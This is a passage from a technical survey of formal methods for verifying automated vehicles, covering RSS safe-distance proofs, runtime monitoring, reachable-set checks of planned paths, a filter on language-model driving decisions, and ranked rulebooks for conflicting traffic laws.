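The formula gives a safe distance of about 83 metres. If it gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero. Maierhofer and colleagues' version gives only 11 metres at this speed, because they assumed that the car brakes much harder and responds sooner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

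The formula compares only where the cars stop, but that is enough to rule out a collision on the way. Once the rear car is going faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops. From then on the gap can only shrink, and it is smallest when both cars are stationary.

A safe distance is useful only with a rule for what to do when the gap is too small. Under RSS, the situation is then "dangerous" and the rear car must make the "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time. After that, while the situation remains dangerous, it must brake at *b_min* or harder and, once stopped, must not set off again.

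Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then argue by induction: they show that if the car is safe at one stage, it will still be safe at the next. Before any collision, there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too small. From that moment, the car follows the manoeuvre that the safe distance was designed for, so it either restores the gap or stops without hitting anything. The same argument applies to every later dangerous situation on the trip.

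With many cars around, the software can work out the proper response to each one separately. Each response sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest limit. This works only because RSS never requires a car to speed up. If a driver also had to accelerate when someone approached quickly from behind, that could conflict with having to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

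RSS is written as equations of motion, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this makes it hard to derive the logical consequences of its rules. The paper gives a version in deontic logic, in which drivers must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. This version deliberately omits the equations, so it can't be used to calculate a safe distance between vehicles.

### Having a computer check the argument

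In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the induction in Isabelle, the theorem prover that Rizaldi used for German traffic rules. They found that the conclusion was true but that the original argument, though it sounds convincing, had gaps.

In their account, the original proof inferred that if the front car is ahead at the start and end of a short interval, the cars don't collide in between. That doesn't follow, because their positions could cross and then cross back. (The example of cars swapping places on the grid involves much the same gap.) The proof also didn't properly handle the moment when a braking car stops and its motion abruptly changes.

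The repair needed a stronger claim. "The cars have not collided" is too weak to carry an induction, because a car one metre behind another at 30 m/s has not collided yet either. Crisafulli and colleagues proved instead that the gap always exceeds the difference between the two cars' braking distances:

`d_min = v_r²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)`

As before, a negative result counts as zero. In the example above, d_min is about 56 metres, while the RSS safe distance is 83. A car that follows RSS brakes whenever the gap is below the safe distance, and the proof shows that this keeps the gap above d_min, which falls as the cars slow down. Since d_min is never negative, the gap never closes completely.

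This proof took 700 lines, and extending it from two cars to any number took about 100 more. Crisafulli and colleagues report that sideways movement was much harder, even though the original paper had presented it as a simple extension. The sideways proof had to distinguish 64 cases because cars drift both left and right, whereas the rear car in the original problem never reverses.

A detailed proof can also show where a rule is stricter than it needs to be. RSS assumes that the rear car might accelerate as hard as possible during its response time, but Crisafulli and colleagues proved that the software can safely use the car's actual acceleration instead. For a car at a steady 110 km/h with a response time of one second, this cut the required gap from 90 to 69 metres under their braking values. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, it shortened the gap by only about a metre, so the improvement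 would matter more for warning human drivers than for a fast computer.

The theorem generously assumes that every car knows the exact position and speed of all the others, never mistakes a pedestrian for a car, and gets precisely the acceleration it chooses. It also assumes that all the cars stay in their lanes and follow the same strategy. The last condition is needed to prove that nobody crashes. For the weaker claim that one particular car never hits the car in front, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need the front car only to avoid reversing or braking harder than b_max.

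*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reaches the same conclusion with a different theorem prover, KeYmaera X, which is designed for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that RSS prevents collisions along a lane, then converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This removes the risk that a programmer introduces a mistake while turning a correct model into software. The researchers tested the code in simulation, and the proof does not cover the brakes and sensors of a real car.

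These proofs are faster to repeat than road tests when the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show that its cars cause a fatal accident less than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Crisafulli and colleagues can rerun their proofs in a few minutes. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) compares formal methods with simulation and road tests, and rates formal methods best for the cost of repeated verification and worst for the realism of their models. The ratings are the reviewers' own judgement, but they match the examples here, where proofs are quick to rerun partly because the models include so little of the car.

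### Proving a faulty car safe

In a 2019 case study, Yuvaraj Selvaraj, Wolfgang Ahrendt and Martin Fabian examined the lateral state manager, an industrial software module that handles lane changes in an automated vehicle under development. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) includes this study and several later ones.

The three researchers applied three methods to the same module. They used a tool called Supremica to check that the software cannot get stuck, meaning that it can always reach a state in which it has finished its task. They also described the module in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state may change, and ran a model checker on the description. The third method was SPARK, in which programmers attach a contract to each piece of code, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. SPARK then tries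 to prove that the code satisfies its contracts.

The methods check different properties. A lane-change module could satisfy all its contracts and still get stuck halfway through a manoeuvre if no contract required it to finish. Selvaraj sensibly concludes that developers need to combine several formal methods to show that an automated driving system is correct. An authority therefore has to ask which properties were verified, and on which model, rather than just whether the software has been "formally verified".

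Writing the models by hand is laborious, and a model can differ from the code it describes. In later work, Selvaraj and colleagues had an algorithm build a model of the lane-change module by interacting with the code. They present this as a proof of concept. The method could eventually make it easier to keep a model up to date as the software changes.

More worryingly, a mistake in the model can make bad software look good. Theorems about cars usually have the form "if these assumptions hold, there is no collision". Such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the assumptions exclude every situation in which the car would crash, one can prove the theorem however badly the car drives.

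An engineer could prove that a controller that never brakes is safe by assuming that the gap to the car in front never falls below the safe distance, perhaps because another part of the software is supposed to ensure this. The proof then excludes every case in which the controller fails to brake and the gap becomes too small. The engineer could also assume that the car in front never slows down, in which case the controller never needs to brake and the proof doesn't reveal the fault.

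Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, together with Jonas Krook, studied errors of this type in 2022, which they called "exploiting" and "unchallenged" controllers. They used differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X, to develop ways to detect such errors. An assessor could also try the cruder check of replacing the controller with one that should obviously fail, such as one with no brakes, and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the theorem provides no information about the original controller.

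A theorem prover can't detect on its own that an assumption is false, because each step of the proof is still valid. Somebody who understands traffic has to read the assumptions and check whether they hold on real roads.

### Drivers that learned from examples

None of the proofs so far covers a neural network. People wrote the junction agent's plans and the RSS equations, so the parts have names and a property can refer to them. A neural network is a long calculation in which no particular number means "the junction is free". It contains perhaps millions of numbers, which a computer adjusted during training until the outputs were good enough.

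Engineers can still prove some things about a network. They can take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the limits within which the output must fall. For a small network whose inputs are a distance and a speed, this might show that it always commands braking when the gap is under 20 metres and closing fast. For a network that takes camera images, even stating the property is difficult. To prove that the car stops for school buses, somebody would have to define mathematically which images show a school bus with its lights flashing, a condition that the formula for the school-bus rule represented with a variable.

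Research on the problem is limited but growing. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, 31 applied formal methods to a robot with at least one learned component, and no year had more than six of them. The survey covers drones, ships and other robots as well as cars. It also includes papers in which only one part of the robot was learned, so the number that verified an entire learned driver must be smaller, and may be zero. The counts stop at 2024, but the 2026 motorway logic of Tulcan and colleagues still assumes that the vehicles are named and their cells are known. Some other part of the car would have to supply that information.

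End-to-end networks, in which one trained network turns camera images directly into steering and speed, are the hardest systems to verify. Fisher and colleagues divided driving decisions into reactions, rules and principles so that engineers could verify each layer with suitable methods, and Alves and colleagues could check the junction agent because its decisions were separate from everything else. An end-to-end network may well stop at stop signs, but it has no separate module for traffic law that an engineer could examine. Retraining it to handle roundabouts better could also change how it behaves at stop signs. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether every software update requires a new round of tests, and learned functions make that question more pressing.

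Developers can avoid part of the problem by leaving the network unverified and limiting what it can do. RSS does not depend on how the driving software works, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using machine learning to choose manoeuvres. If the network outputs more acceleration than RSS allows, a simple verified program can override it. The proof then needs to cover only the simple program.

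However, that program needs the distance to the car in front, which in practice may come from another neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors with statistics. They propose at least two independent sensing systems, so that the car misses an object only if both systems do. If each missed something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. By their estimate, a company could check the individual systems with on the order of 100,000 hours of data, far less than it would need to test the combined system. This reduction depends on the failures being unrelated, and heavy rain can interfere with cameras and laser scanners at the same time.

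A limiter also enforces only the rules written into it. For example, a network restricted by RSS could keep a provably safe distance from every car it detects and still run a stop sign at an empty junction.

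## Checking the rules while the vehicle drives

A proof completed before deployment has to cover every arrangement of traffic that its model allows, but a car on the road faces only one at a time. The road users around it can move only so far in the next few seconds, so an onboard computer can check everything they might do in that time. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue for verifying each planned path during the drive because no two situations are alike, and even if engineers grouped similar ones together, there would be far too many to verify in advance.

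In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already demonstrated the approach in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. They considered the car safe if the space it might occupy never overlapped the space anyone else might occupy.

### Scoring how well a car kept a rule

The simplest check during a drive is a runtime monitor, software that compares what the car is doing with a formal rule. If the rule is written in signal temporal logic, the monitor can calculate a robustness score as well as a yes-or-no result. The score is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much.

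For a comparison such as "the gap is larger than the required gap", the score at each moment is the gap minus the required gap. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the logical operators combine these scores. "Always" takes the lowest score in the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. For "A until B", each moment at which B might occur gets the lower of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then, and the highest of these values is the overall score.

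Suppose one car is following another on a motorway at 30 m/s when the front car slows down. The required gaps below come from the safe-distance formula with Maierhofer and colleagues' values.

| Time (s) | Rear car (m/s) | Front car (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Gap minus required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 22 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 21 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 26 | 18 | 21.8 | −3.8 |
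| 3 | 27 | 25 | 15 | 14.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The car must always keep the required gap, so its score is the lowest number in the last column, −3.8 metres. If the front car had braked as hard as possible at the two-second mark, the rear car would have needed 3.8 metres more road than it had. (The average of the last column is positive, so an average would have hidden the violation.)

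Scores for different rules are harder to compare. Driving 3.8 metres too close and driving 3.8 km/h too fast are not equally serious, so someone has to put the rules on a common scale before the lowest score across them means much.

A monitor that checks only what has already happened reports this violation at two seconds, when the rear car is too close. In the example, the car brakes and recovers. If the front car had braked hard at that moment, braking could not have prevented a crash. Mehdipour and colleagues explain that engineers call a situation an inevitable collision state when every path still open to the car ends in a collision. A warning that arrives in such a state is too late to prevent the crash, though it may help investigators afterwards.

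One remedy is to monitor the plan instead. Driving software plans the car's motion a few seconds ahead and replans many times a second. Rizaldi proposes that the car execute a plan only if the monitor certifies it. But whether a plan keeps a safe distance also depends on what the car in front does. If the monitor assumes that the car in front will keep a steady speed and its driver brakes, a certified plan can still end in a crash.

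### One planning cycle

In 2020 Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published a method that checks each plan against every lawful movement of the other road users. *The accident preventers* (2020), an article from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes how it works. The car never drives without a fail-safe path, an emergency manoeuvre that the software has already verified. One planning cycle then goes roughly as follows:

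1. The software calculates a reachable set for each road user, which contains every position and speed that the road user could have at each moment over the next three to six seconds.
2. It checks that the path it intends to drive stays clear of all these sets.
3. It looks for a new fail-safe path that branches off at the end of the next short stretch of the intended path, and checks that path in the same way.
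4. If both checks succeed, the car drives the next stretch and keeps the new fail-safe path in reserve. If either fails, the car follows the fail-safe path it already had.

Reachable sets grow quickly. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further along, a range of 5.5 metres. After two seconds it will be between about 6 metres (if it brakes to a stop) and 26 metres further along, a range of about 20 metres.

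Calculating reachable sets exactly would take too long, so the Munich software uses simplified road users that are more agile than real ones. The resulting sets are larger than necessary but include everything a real car or pedestrian could do. This overestimate can make the car too cautious, but it can't cause the software to miss a possible collision.

Assuming that other road users obey the law keeps the reachable sets small enough to be useful. An oncoming car that accelerated sideways at 4 m/s² would cross a 3.5-metre lane in about 1.3 seconds. If the software allowed for that, the reachable set of every oncoming car would soon cover the lane ahead, and on a two-way street the software would rarely find a path that passed the check. Traffic law requires oncoming cars to stay on their own side, so the software leaves those movements out.

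The safety argument is inductive, as it was for RSS. The car starts with a verified fail-safe path and moves on only when it has another, so it always has one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) makes the same argument for a planner that adjusts a rejected path several times and uses the old fail-safe path only if those adjustments fail.

That paper also describes a trade-off in choosing the emergency manoeuvre. A car at 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s², the value used in the paper's evaluation, and about 1.7 seconds at 8 m/s². Gentle braking is more comfortable, but the software must predict the traffic for twice as long. As the reachable sets grow, more paths fail the check and the car drives too cautiously.

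On a motorway, the fail-safe path can end with a verified cruise controller maintaining the distance to the vehicle ahead instead of with a complete stop, which is not always the best final state.

The Munich team tested the method in simulations based on data it had recorded while driving an automated vehicle through the city. According to TUM, the predictions were correct, and the software prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies without making it drive worse. This is Althoff's own summary in a university article, and BMW helped fund the work, so the results need independent confirmation.

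Speed had been one of the main obstacles. Pek complained that earlier online verification was too slow for planners that replan at least 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per cycle. TUM reports that the new software evaluates sensor data every millisecond. In later work from the same university, verifying a decision took 33 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 18, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The average is within the 50-millisecond limit, but some of the slower checks would exceed it.

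### Repairing a plan that breaks a rule

A plan can avoid every collision and still have the vehicle run a stop sign. When a monitor finds such a violation, the vehicle usually discards the plan and makes a new one. The method of Lin, Xing and colleagues repairs the plan instead, which takes less computation and avoids sudden changes that might confuse other drivers.

The method keeps the original plan for as long as possible. It first finds the time to violation, the moment at which the plan breaks the rule. It then looks for the time to comply, the last moment at which the car could leave the plan and still obey the rule. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a stop line at 10 m/s and plans to drive straight through. It would break the rule after 3 seconds. If the car can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it must leave the plan within about 2.4 seconds.

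The software has to choose how to satisfy the rule before it can calculate this. The stop-line formula is satisfied if any one of several conditions holds throughout the plan, such as that the line stays ahead of the car or that the car has already stood in front of it long enough. A logic solver lists the combinations of conditions that would satisfy the rule and starts with the conditions that look easiest to change.

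Lin, Xing and colleagues judge how easy a change would be with a different robustness score, which also avoids comparing metres with km/h. They simulate many possible futures for the car and calculate the share that meet each condition. A condition that the car now breaks in 20% of its simulated futures gets a score of −0.2, and one that it breaks in 90% gets −0.9. The solver tries the first before the second. Running these simulations on the road would be slow, so they calculate the scores in advance from recorded traffic and train a statistical model to estimate them during the drive.

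In the stop-line example, the solver might choose to keep the car behind the line. The software finds the latest moment for braking, calculates which positions comply with the rule from then on, and picks a smooth path through them. If none exist, it goes back to the solver for another option. If every option fails, the car can use its fail-safe path or a planner that breaks the rules as little as possible.

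The researchers tested the method in simulators and on a real vehicle. The vehicle's original plan would have taken it across a marked line, but the repaired plan made it stop there. The researchers report that the repairs were reliable and fast enough for driving.

Two shortcuts make this speed possible. When the software looks for the time to comply, it considers only a few manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering. It also mostly requires a single condition to hold for the whole plan, although the law would allow the car to meet one condition at first and another later. The software may therefore miss a repair that exists. Leaving the plan at the last possible moment also requires the hardest permitted braking, so passengers and the driver behind might prefer an earlier repair.

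The repair software sits between the planner and the controls and needs only the planned path, so it works with any planner, which would help an assessor. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should put traffic rules explicitly in one place, because in today's automated vehicles the rules are typically scattered through the software and often only implicit.

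### Filtering a language model's decisions

Repair works best when the original plan is nearly right. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) is designed for plans from a large language model, which may be badly wrong. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". The software turns each action into a temporal-logic formula, adds the formalised traffic rules, and calculates which states the car could reach while following both the action and the rules. If no such state exists at some moment, it rejects the action and checks the next. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

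In one test, a car was driving at 28 km/h towards a German junction with traffic lights, and its user had asked it to drive faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The software rejected this because after 2.4 seconds every position the car could reach overlapped the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. It rejected the second suggestion, changing lanes at a steady speed, for a similar reason. The third, slowing down in the same lane, was safe but not lawful. At its speed, the car would have had to brake abruptly to restore a safe distance, which another rule forbids without good reason, so it made a fail-safe stop.

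Lin, Illing and Althoff then compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives without a formal check. They used three simulated motorway settings, with 30 six-second runs in each. The table gives the results for four lanes of dense traffic, where DiLu did worst. "Without rules" means the software checked only for collisions.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time at a safe distance | Time obeying the rule on abrupt braking | Time obeying all three rules | Distance driven |
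|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 40% | 49% | 27% | 95 m |
| SanDRA, one predicted path per vehicle, without rules | 73% | 58% | 65% | 36% | 94 m |
| SanDRA, one predicted path per vehicle, with rules | 97% | 91% | 88% | 66% | 68 m |
| SanDRA, reachable sets, without rules | 100% | 71% | 48% | 47% | 89 m |
| SanDRA, reachable sets, with rules | 100% | 92% | 80% | 70% | 70 m |

No run broke the third rule, the speed limit. The time percentages somewhat exaggerate DiLu's faults, because a run that ended in a crash earned no credit for the remaining seconds. The distances cover completed runs only.

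Using reachable sets prevented every collision in all three settings, but predicting a single path for each vehicle did not, even with the traffic rules added. This is good evidence for considering everything other drivers might do.

The results for traffic law are weaker. Even the best version obeyed all three rules only about 70% of the time, although every action it approved had passed a check against them. Lin, Illing and Althoff explain that most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to start with emergency braking. The check can't undo a violation that has already happened, and the fail-safe manoeuvre guarantees safety but not compliance with the rules. With the rules switched on, the car used that manoeuvre for about a quarter of the time and covered roughly a fifth less distance than with reachable sets alone.

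The language model contributed little. There were only 12 possible combinations of actions, and checking all of them took less time than waiting for the model to answer. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 77 metres in that time. A much smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Adding the traffic rules to the model's instructions made it only slightly more likely to put a safe action first, so an authority would have little reason to accept such instructions in place of a formal check.

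### Whether the car follows the path

All these checks apply to a planned path, and the guarantee no longer holds if the car strays from it. A controller issues the steering and speed commands, and it is ordinary software that may differ from the model in the proof. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving platform used in research and on real roads.

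Ishii first used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for continuous motion, to analyse a simplified vehicle heading for a waypoint on its planned path. The model allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions, such as leaving enough distance to reach the right speed in time, and leaves out how the controller chooses its commands. Ishii proved that a vehicle meeting these conditions stays within a narrow band around the arc to the waypoint, and that its speed is within the intended range if it reaches the waypoint.

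The theorem covers the real controller, however it works, as long as its commands meet the conditions. Ishii therefore modified Autoware to record its commands and wrote a monitor to check them. The real code drove simulated cars on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once in a simple simulator and once in a more realistic one. The monitor split the recordings into more than 4,000 short stretches, each ending when the car reached or missed a waypoint.

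With a tolerance of 20 centimetres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the car met all the conditions and reached the waypoint in 84% of stretches in the simple simulator and 77% in the realistic one. With a position tolerance of 5 centimetres, these figures fell to 64% and 44%. Most of the remaining stretches either failed the starting conditions, so the theorem did not apply, or broke a condition on the way and missed the waypoint.

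In these runs, the car reached the waypoint in every stretch where it met all the conditions. The proof shows only that some sequence of commands would reach the waypoint, not that Autoware's own commands would.

Ishii concludes that the controller is accurate to about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. A planner could use these figures to decide how much room to leave around a fail-safe path. The real errors are probably larger, because the cars were simulated and because planning or control failures left 7 routes in one simulator and 19 in the other with no recording. The monitor ran only after the drives. Ishii considers it fast enough to run on board but leaves that, and any proof about avoiding collisions, to future work.

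A monitor alone can detect that the car is off course, but it can't show that the car will stay on course if the conditions are met. An assessor can use the monitor and the theorem together to identify which parts of a drive the proof covered.

### When another road user breaks the law

Every guarantee based on lawful reachable sets depends on other road users obeying traffic rules. Althoff and colleagues write that a vehicle's compliance with the rules can be fully controlled unless others break them, and SanDRA's guarantee against collisions has the same limit.

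A road user's offence matters only if it takes them outside the reachable set that the software predicted. Some offences don't, because the sets are deliberately too large. In SanDRA's tests, they allowed other vehicles to accelerate at up to 12 m/s², more than most cars can manage even when braking.

Suppose a driver runs a red light at 50 km/h and will reach the self-driving car's path in 1.4 seconds. The software excluded this movement when it checked the intended path and the fail-safe path, so neither is certain to avoid the other car. In the next cycle, it can detect the offence, stop assuming that this driver obeys the law, and search for a new path. But the induction depended on always having a verified path in reserve, and now there may be none. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 1.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². The self-driving car may still avoid the crash by braking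 or swerving, but nobody has proved that it will.

The remaining claim is about responsibility. Until another road user broke the law, the car was driving in a way that could not cause a collision with anyone who obeyed it. This would help a responsible operator avoid liability, as Althoff and colleagues point out, but it would be much less help to an injured passenger.

The condition that following vehicles keep a safe distance often fails in ordinary traffic. More than a third of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway recordings followed too closely. If a self-driving car makes a fail-safe stop with a tailgater behind it, the tailgater may well hit it. The law would probably blame the driver behind, and the proof would still be valid because it covers only cases where the condition holds.

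Engineers can extend the guarantee to more offences by other drivers by including them in the reachable sets. Allowing for a driver who follows too closely would rule out some hard stops and favour gentler fail-safe braking, which requires the car to look further ahead. Allowing for drivers who might enter the wrong lane at any moment would leave the car almost nowhere to go. An authority that relies on such a proof therefore has to decide which offences the car must be able to handle safely, and tailgating is common enough to be a strong candidate.

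## When traffic rules conflict or have to be broken

When a lorry breaks down and blocks most of its lane on a two-way road with a solid white centre line, human drivers wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and go round it. If a manufacturer has proved that its ADS never crosses a solid line, the car can't go round, and a monitor that checks the rule literally would report a violation by every driver who did.

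Traffic rules often conflict or have to be broken. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car has to disobey either the officer or the light. It may also have to leave its lane or edge over a stop line to make way for an ambulance. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of an American highway where the limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80. Driving at either speed may increase the risk of an accident.

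### What the law allows

Traffic law itself settles some of these cases. Under the Vienna Convention, an authorised officer's directions take precedence over traffic lights, road markings and the general rules, so a car faces no legal conflict once it recognises that an officer is directing it through a red light. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross double white lines if the line nearer to them is solid, but lets them do so to pass a stationary vehicle, such as a stopped lorry, when the road is clear.

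Drivers who make way for an ambulance aren't always exempt from other traffic rules. Under Rule 219 of the British Highway Code, drivers should let an ambulance pass while complying with all traffic signs, so a driver who crosses a red light to make room commits an offence. The German code requires everyone to clear the way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren.

The Highway Code's "must" and "should" roughly rank its rules, although a court can use a driver's failure to follow a "should" rule as evidence of, for example, careless driving. But a rule's legal force is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to break. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 15 mph along a road with a solid line. Overtaking drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres, and they must not cross the line, because the exception for passing cyclists only applies up to 10 mph. A driver who insists on passing has to break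 one of these rules, and a driver who followed the ranking would pass too close, which is probably more dangerous than crossing the line.

Outside the listed exceptions, a driver may be able to plead necessity. English courts accept a version called duress of circumstances, for people who broke a traffic law because they reasonably feared death or serious injury and who did no more than a reasonable person would have done. This defence wouldn't cover passing the lorry, because nobody's life depends on it. Fisher and colleagues reported a stricter rule in Germany, which bans speeding even to save a life. That ban is probably less absolute than it sounds, because the German statute on minor offences has a general necessity clause for cases where the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed.

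It is unclear whether a manufacturer could use the defence of necessity when its car breaks a traffic rule. Courts consider that defence after the event, for one person who had a few seconds to decide, whereas an engineer decides months ahead for every car that will run the software.

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a Level 4 vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may be remote and who decides whether to approve it.

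Henry Prakken (2017) shows in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* that much of this difficulty arises because the law is written for human readers. He finds that Dutch traffic law contains exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and provisions that make sense only with common-sense knowledge. Human drivers use their judgement in such cases, and a court can decide later whether it was good enough. A car designed to follow the rules literally lacks that judgement. Dutch law also has a general ban on endangering or obstructing other traffic, which a car could violate while obeying every specific rule, perhaps by waiting behind a lorry for hours.

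### Ranking the rules

Engineers can write each exception into a rule or list it separately using defeasible logic, but either way they have to anticipate it. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) say that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is often intractable. Engineers can instead rank the rules and let the software determine which one to break when they conflict.

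*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that assigns a number to a complete course of events, including everyone else's movements. Zero means the car kept the rule, and larger numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit, the number might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision with people, it might be the energy transferred to their bodies.

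The size of the number a rule returns matters when the car can't keep the rule. If the speed rule returned only "kept" or "broken", a car that had exceeded the limit for one second to avoid a crash could not improve its result under that rule by slowing down again.

The software treats outcome x as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x. When each rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order. The software compares the outcomes on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie.

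A rulebook can also leave the ranking incomplete. Formally, the ranking is a preorder, which is like a partial order but allows ties. Tied rules can share a combined score. Other pairs of rules may have no defined relation, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals in Wongpiromsarn's example. If one outcome is better for property and another is better for animals, neither ranks above the other, and the manufacturer can choose between them. Manas and colleagues describe a variant by Xiao and others that removes this freedom by sorting the rules into classes and ranking every class.

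An authority could publish an incomplete rulebook and let manufacturers fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank unranked rules, merge tied ones or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference the original rulebook settled. This is not guaranteed for rules added higher up. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals.

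### Four ranked rules and a lorry

Suppose an authority ranks four rules for the broken-down lorry. From the top, they are to avoid collisions, keep 1.5 metres away from people, stay off the far side of the solid line, and make progress. The car has four possible plans, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Plan | Speed at collision (m/s) | Missing clearance (m) | Time over the line (s) | Delay (s) |
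|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait for a gap, then cross the line | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Cross at once and hit an oncoming car | 8 | 0 | 3 | 30 |

The collision rule eliminates crossing immediately, and the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past the lorry driver. That leaves staying put, which involves no time over the line, and crossing when there is a gap, which puts the car over the line for six seconds. The car therefore stays put, and the software never compares the delays.

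When the car plans again a minute later, it reaches the same decision, because in a strict ranking no amount of delay outweighs even the briefest violation of a higher rule. The car therefore waits until somebody tows the lorry away. Proving that the software follows the ranking would not reveal the problem, because it does follow the ranking. An assessor would have to check separately that the car eventually gets past, as Alves and colleagues did for their junction.

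The authority could adopt the written British exception, so that crossing the line to pass a stationary vehicle on a clear road counts as zero violation. Crossing at a gap then scores the same as staying put on the top three rules and causes less delay. This is the easiest fix to defend, because the legislature has already decided the question and engineers can put the exception into the formula they verify. However, vehicles queuing at a red light are also stationary, so a car that applied the exception literally would overtake them. The exception also does not cover a fallen tree, which is not a vehicle.

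**A waiting threshold.** The authority could relax the line rule after the lane has been blocked for, say, 60 seconds:

`G( cross → ( clear ∧ H[0,60] blocked ) )`

H ("historically") means that a condition has held throughout the stated period, here 60 seconds. The rule covers trees and anything else that blocks the lane. But 60 seconds is a long time for drivers stuck behind a breakdown, and far too short at a level crossing where the barrier stays down for several minutes. Waiting also doesn't make an illegal manoeuvre legal, so where the law has no exception, the authority would be approving an offence.

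If making progress ranked above staying within the lane line, a car would pass an obstacle at the first gap in traffic, but it would also cross the line to save a few seconds behind a tractor. Censi and colleagues avoid this by splitting progress into two rules. Their example puts a blockage rule at the top, which a plan breaks only if an obstacle stops the car altogether, and path length at the bottom. Waiting therefore ranks as the worst plan. How the car passes the obstacle depends on the order of the two rules in between, clearance and lane keeping. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the software crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher, and squeezed past inside the lane when lane keeping did.

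Their example has a parked vehicle and no people. With the lorry driver in the road, ranking the blockage rule first would be a mistake, because the car would squeeze past the driver instead of waiting if no gap came. A better order puts blockage below clearance to people and above the solid line, so that the car crosses the line when there is a gap and otherwise waits. The car still has to tell a breakdown from a queue, so its sensors and software must make the same judgement that the written exception requires.

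### Finding the plan that breaks the least

Once the rules are ranked, the software has to find the best plan quickly. This is called minimum-violation planning. The usual method finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, fixes that as a constraint, and then does the same for each rule down the list.

Halder and colleagues replaced this sequence with a single calculation. They score each violation in signal temporal logic and sort the scores into bands, so that a tiny difference on one rule doesn't outweigh a large difference on a less important one. Under a strict ranking without bands, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with 3.006 and 2, because the first number is for the more important rule. They then combine the band numbers into one binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits.

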